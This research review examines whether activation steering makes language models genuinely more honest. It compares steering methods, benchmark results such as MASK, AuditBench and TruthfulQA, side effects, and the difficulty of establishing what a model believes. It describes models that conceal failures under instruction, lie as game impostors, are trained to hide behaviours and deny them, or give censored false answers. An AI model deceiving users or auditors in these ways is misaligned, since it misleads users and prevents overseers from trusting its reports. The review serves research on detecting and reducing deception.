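Steering can raise scores on tests of truthfulness and honesty for at least three reasons. It may make the model's answers better reflect what it already represents as true, lead the model to play the role of an honest speaker, or increase the caution and phrasing that score well on these tests. More than one of these explanations may be correct, but they predict different results.

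### Three explanations of the gains

If steering brings out what the model represents as true, it should help only where the model has the right information. The same direction should also work whether an instruction, an incentive or its training made the model lie.

If steering puts the model in the role of an honest speaker, its answers should resemble those it gives when told to be honest, and a good prompt should work about as well. This explanation is hard to distinguish from the first, because an honest speaker normally says what it believes. The two would differ when the role calls for something untrue. For instance, a model playing a candid employee might confess to a mistake it had no reason to think it had made. Scott Alexander raised a related doubt in *The Road To Honest AI*. When a vector for power-seeking makes a model write that it wants to take over the world, has the model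 become more power-seeking, or is it only mentioning power-seeking more?

If steering makes a model more cautious and changes how it phrases answers, the gains should be largest on tests that reward declining, hedging or contradicting. Changes unrelated to honesty might produce similar gains. The TruthfulQA results fit this explanation fairly well, because the test contains surface cues and "I have no comment" replies became more common under Inference-Time Intervention. But caution cannot explain why layer-weighted steering raised the share of plainly honest answers on MASK.

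### Steering only the tokens that look dishonest

Much of the recent evidence for honesty steering comes from *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, by Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues. They wrote 50 training scenarios in which the operator's instructions give Llama-3.3-70B a role and a specific failure, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and the affected user then asks about it. One version of the instructions ends by telling the model to report truthfully, and the other ends by telling it to deflect. They averaged the activations over each reply and trained a linear probe to separate the honest replies from the dishonest ones. The probe provides a direction for honesty and a boundary between honest and dishonest activations.

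Uniform steering adds the same vector to every token's activation. The two selective methods first compute the activation's projection p onto the honesty direction and leave the token alone if p is above the boundary m. If p is below the boundary, the target method moves it to a fixed value on the honest side, while the mirror method moves it to

p + 2α(m − p)

With α = 1, this reflects the projection across the boundary. If the boundary is at 1, a projection of −2 is 3 below it and moves to 4, which is 3 above. A projection of 0.9 moves only to 1.1. The mirror method therefore makes large changes only to tokens that are far on the dishonest side, whereas the target method would move both projections to the same value.

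The settings that worked best on Llama were much stronger than a reflection. The mirror method used α = 4, which would move a value of −2 to 22 and a value of 0.9 to 1.7. The target method aimed for a point 36 standard deviations beyond the average for honest replies, measured on whole-reply averages, which normally vary less than single tokens. So both methods can push activations well past where honest replies normally lie.

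The table shows the gains and losses from each method on Llama-3.3-70B. The first column gives a language model's ratings of Llama's honesty in 112 new scenarios where the instructions told Llama to deflect. MMLU tests general knowledge. AlpacaEval compares answers to ordinary requests with those of the unsteered model, so 50% means steering did no harm.

| Method | Honesty rating (0–100) | MASK honesty (%) | MMLU (%) | AlpacaEval wins (%) |
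|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24 | 53.6 | 82.2 | 50 |
| Uniform | 75 | 77.1 | about 69 | about 9 |
| Target | 77 | 81.2 | 65.8 | about 9 |
| Mirror | 62 | 75.5 | 78.9 | about 42 |

The target method gave the best honesty scores, but it damaged the model's general abilities about as badly as uniform steering. On Llama, activations for ordinary questions tend to fall near or below the honesty boundary, so the target method makes large changes to tokens unrelated to lying. The mirror method makes only small changes to those tokens.

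Results differed on a second model, Qwen3.6-27B. The target method largely preserved the model's general abilities but raised its honesty rating only from 31 to 66. The mirror method raised the rating only to 54, while uniform steering raised it to 80. Selective steering seems to preserve general abilities better partly because its overall effect is weaker.

### One direction, several kinds of lying

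Herbster and colleagues then applied the same Llama vector, without relearning it, to lies that did not come from an instruction to deflect. In the game *Among Us*, a few impostors must deceive the other players, called crewmates, to win. Steering the two impostors toward honesty raised the crewmates' win rate from 49% to 95% with the target method and to 80% with the mirror method.

An impostor can also lose because it plays badly, whether or not it lies. Herbster and colleagues discount this possibility, arguing that the selective methods restore honesty without measurable loss of ability. But the target method lowered this model's MMLU score by 16 points, so the mirror method's 80% is better evidence.

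AuditBench, a benchmark for alignment audits, uses models that their developers trained to have a hidden behaviour and not to admit it. An AI agent investigates each model and tries to identify the behaviour. The agent succeeded in 83% to 91% of cases with the new steering methods as one of its tools, compared with 42% to 44% without steering and 35% to 39% with the benchmark's original honesty-steering tool. This is evidence that steering does more than make a model sound candid, because a model that was only imitating a confession would not be expected to name the right behaviour.

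In the last experiment, the researchers fine-tuned Llama on risky financial advice, which also made it misaligned on unrelated subjects (emergent misalignment). Its MASK score fell from 56.3% to 46.2%. Steering raised it to 79.4% with the target method and 74.6% with the mirror method, both well above the score before fine-tuning. But fine-tuning had also raised the share of misaligned answers on other questions from zero to 40.7%, and steering reduced it only to 24.2% and 20.8% respectively. The vector apparently affects honesty more than good behaviour in general.

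Herbster and colleagues extracted this vector before the fine-tuning, and they conclude that fine-tuning did not rotate the honesty direction. The result shows only that the direction did not rotate very far, because if two directions are 45 degrees apart, a push along one still moves the activation about 70% as far along the other.

### Is the model's representation different, or only its text?

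Herbster and colleagues say that their results reflect a "genuine representational shift" and are not artefacts of how the judge scores. They offer three checks:

- They measured how similar the steered replies were in meaning to replies the model gave under honest instructions. The similarity peaked at about the same layers where the judge saw the largest gains.
- They computed how probable the steered text was according to the unsteered model under honest instructions. For the selective methods, the text was most natural near the chosen steering strength.
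- They had the same judge compare pairs of replies instead of rating them one at a time, and it ranked the steering strengths in much the same order.

These checks make it less likely that the gains come from a quirk of the rating scale. However, all three examine the model's output, so they cannot show what the model represents as true. The role explanation also predicts the resemblance to replies under honest instructions.

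The ratings in the table come from steering every token, including those in the prompt, which gave honesty ratings of 62 to 77. When Herbster and colleagues steered only the tokens the model generated, honesty reached 38 to 42. Most of the gain depended on changing how the model processed the prompt, which contained the instruction to deflect. The researchers suggest that steering weakens this instruction before the model starts to write. If so, much of the effect in these scenarios resembles replacing a dishonest instruction with an honest one, which by itself brought the rating to 93. That fits the role explanation better than the idea that steering retrieves a suppressed belief as the model answers. Weakening an instruction does not explain the AuditBench results as easily, because the concealment there came from training.

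### Effects on other behaviours

Steering along one direction also moves an activation along any other direction that is not at right angles to it. Take the direction for truth from the earlier example, (0.6, 0.8), and suppose that the direction for an old-fashioned writing style is (1, 0). The overlap between them is their dot product:

0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.6

If the directions for a style and for truth each have length 1 and their dot product is 0.6, steering toward the style with strength 3 also moves the activation 1.8 along the truth direction. If the dot product were −0.6, it would move the activation 1.8 toward falsehood. Steering toward truth with the same strength changes style by the same amount. Even directions at right angles can interact in later layers, which combine the activation's numbers in more complicated ways.

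In *StyliTruth*, Shen, Sun and colleagues (2026) found this kind of overlap in practice. They steered Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat toward the style of Shakespeare or of the Chinese novel *Dream of the Red Chamber*, then asked it TruthfulQA questions. Without steering, 68% of its answers to the Chinese version were both true and informative. Two standard steering methods, including Inference-Time Intervention, reduced this to between 10% and 29% when used to impose the novel's style. Judges may find archaic prose harder to assess, but one Shakespearean answer was plainly false, claiming that parrots, magpies and canaries had some skill at arithmetic.

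The researchers traced the problem to attention heads that carry information about both style and truth, where the two directions overlapped more than in other heads. To fix this, they removed the style directions from the activation differences between true and false answers before computing a truth direction, so that the two no longer overlapped. This raised the share of answers that were both true and informative back to 50%, still well below the unsteered model. The drop in truthfulness was unintended. The overlap also offers a mechanism for the third explanation, because a vector meant to promote truth could also change phrasing.

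*SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) looks for such cross-effects more broadly, measuring how steering one safety-related behaviour affects others. According to Herbster and colleagues, it found substantial entanglement, meaning that steering often changed behaviours it wasn't meant to change. They also cite work by Xiong and colleagues (2026) in which harmless-looking steering made models easier to jailbreak (talk out of their safety rules). It is hard to say how large these effects are for honesty vectors because, as *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) points out, each existing benchmark covers only some kinds of side effect and some steering methods. AxBench, for example, covers 500 steering targets but checks for side effects only on fluency and instruction-following.

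### Comparisons with prompts and fine-tuning

Several studies have found simpler methods to be as good as steering or better. In November 2025, Anthropic published *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection Techniques on a Diverse Suite of Dishonest Models*, in which Wang, Treutlein and colleagues tested 32 models that showed different forms of dishonesty. The newsletter *AI Safety at the Frontier* reports that the best method was fine-tuning on general examples of honest answers, unrelated to the tests. It raised honesty from 27% to 65%, according to a summary titled *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models*. Steering had only a weak effect.

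In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) studied Alibaba's Qwen3 models, which had not been trained to lie for the sake of an experiment. These models often give false answers about subjects censored in China, such as the Tiananmen Square protests, but sometimes answer the same questions correctly. The researchers asked 90 such questions ten times each and checked the answers against more than 1,500 facts. They counted a fact as stated if more answers stated it than contradicted it, and as contradicted if the reverse was true.

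| Method | Qwen3-32B: stated / contradicted (%) | Qwen3-VL-8B: stated / contradicted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 68.8 / 22.2 | 26.5 / 43.8 |
| Honesty instruction | 76.1 / 19.6 | 26.9 / 42.0 |
| Steering | 84.9 / 9.9 | 39.5 / 37.0 |
| Few-shot examples | 85.9 / 8.3 | 49.7 / 37.9 |
| Honesty fine-tuning | 77.3 / 16.6 | 73.2 / 20.2 |

On the larger model, steering did about as well as few-shot examples and better than fine-tuning or an instruction. On the smaller model, it beat only the instruction, and fine-tuning did far better. The steered models stated more facts and contradicted fewer, so caution cannot explain the gains. The vector came from true statements on unrelated subjects, paired with honest and dishonest instructions, so it could not have taught the models anything about Tiananmen Square. The models must already have contained those facts, as the first explanation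 requires.

Even so, getting a model to reveal information may not be the same as making it more honest. Few-shot prompting also helped when the examples were random chat exchanges unrelated to truthfulness, as did fine-tuning on ordinary chat data. Casademunt and colleagues suggest that some of the most successful methods work by impairing the model's ability to hide information. Steering could work the same way. A model that censors less because of steering would score better on these questions but might be no more honest about anything else.

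*Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are*, a LessWrong post, describes experiments that trained models to give either true or false final answers on an unrelated task, such as guessing whether a text's author was male or female. Both kinds of training changed the models' answers to the censorship questions in the same way. These experiments used training instead of steering, but they show that a model's score on an honesty test can change for reasons that have little to do with honesty.

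Herbster and colleagues attribute much of earlier steering's weak results to poor data for computing the vector and a poor choice of layer. They searched all 80 layers of Llama and cut dishonesty on MASK by about 60%, compared with the 15% reduction Wang and colleagues got from steering. The explanation about layers is plausible because Casademunt and colleagues tried only two depths, halfway and three quarters of the way through each model, and tuned their settings on ten questions, while Herbster's best layer in Llama was about a third of the way through.

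The evidence on data is less clear. Casademunt and colleagues also tried a vector from a single pair of replies, one admitting to deception and one denying it, and it did about as well as their vector from a much larger set of pairs. Neither the pair nor the larger set resembled Herbster's scenarios, in which the model wrote its own honest and dishonest replies, so this result does not refute the explanation. But Herbster's work differs from the earlier studies in several ways, so it is impossible to tell how much each difference contributed.

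### Knowing what a model believes

A false statement is a lie only if the model believes it is false, which is a problem for all of these studies. Smith and Chughtai (2025) argue that researchers cannot properly evaluate a lie detector without clear examples of honest and deceptive behaviour, including the strategic deception that worries them most. Researchers need the same kind of examples to show that steering makes a model more honest. Otherwise, the steering may instead be correcting errors, changing a role the model was playing or undoing a habit it learned in training.

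Good examples of lying models are scarce. In *Did you lie?*, a UK AI Security Institute study, Cooney, Africa and Irving examined seven families of models that other researchers had trained to lie. For most families, they found only limited evidence that the model held the belief it was supposedly hiding. Fine-tuning a model to say something false might change what it represents as true, in which case the model is wrong but not lying. To avoid this, Cooney and colleagues built 13 models that reason in text before answering, and used that reasoning to check what each model believed.

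The researchers describe a limit of this solution in a post about *Did you lie?*. Showing that a model believes something contrary to what it says is itself a form of lie detection, so testers can build examples only from lies that someone can already detect in some setting, which may not include the lies that matter most. Even ordinary labelling is difficult. In August 2026, researchers writing on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog reviewed their own examples of lies by open models and changed about a quarter of the labels, often because confusion is hard to tell from deception.

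The steering experiments vary in how well they deal with this. In Herbster's scenarios, the prompt states the failure that the model must disclose, so the model almost certainly has the information. But the failure is fictional, and a model that conceals it is playing a role it was given. The censored Qwen models offer better evidence of a hidden belief. When Casademunt and colleagues showed these models their own answers as if another model had written them, the models told true answers from false ones with 86% and 83% accuracy, averaged over the two kinds of answer.

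MASK treats a model's consistent answer to neutral questions as its belief. This works for comparing ordinary models, as Ren and colleagues do, but it can fail when a model is steered. Suppose an unsteered model answers correctly when asked neutrally but falsely under pressure. If steering made it give the false answer both times, the two answers would match, and MASK would count the response as honest. Testers can rule this out only by also recording what the model believed before steering.
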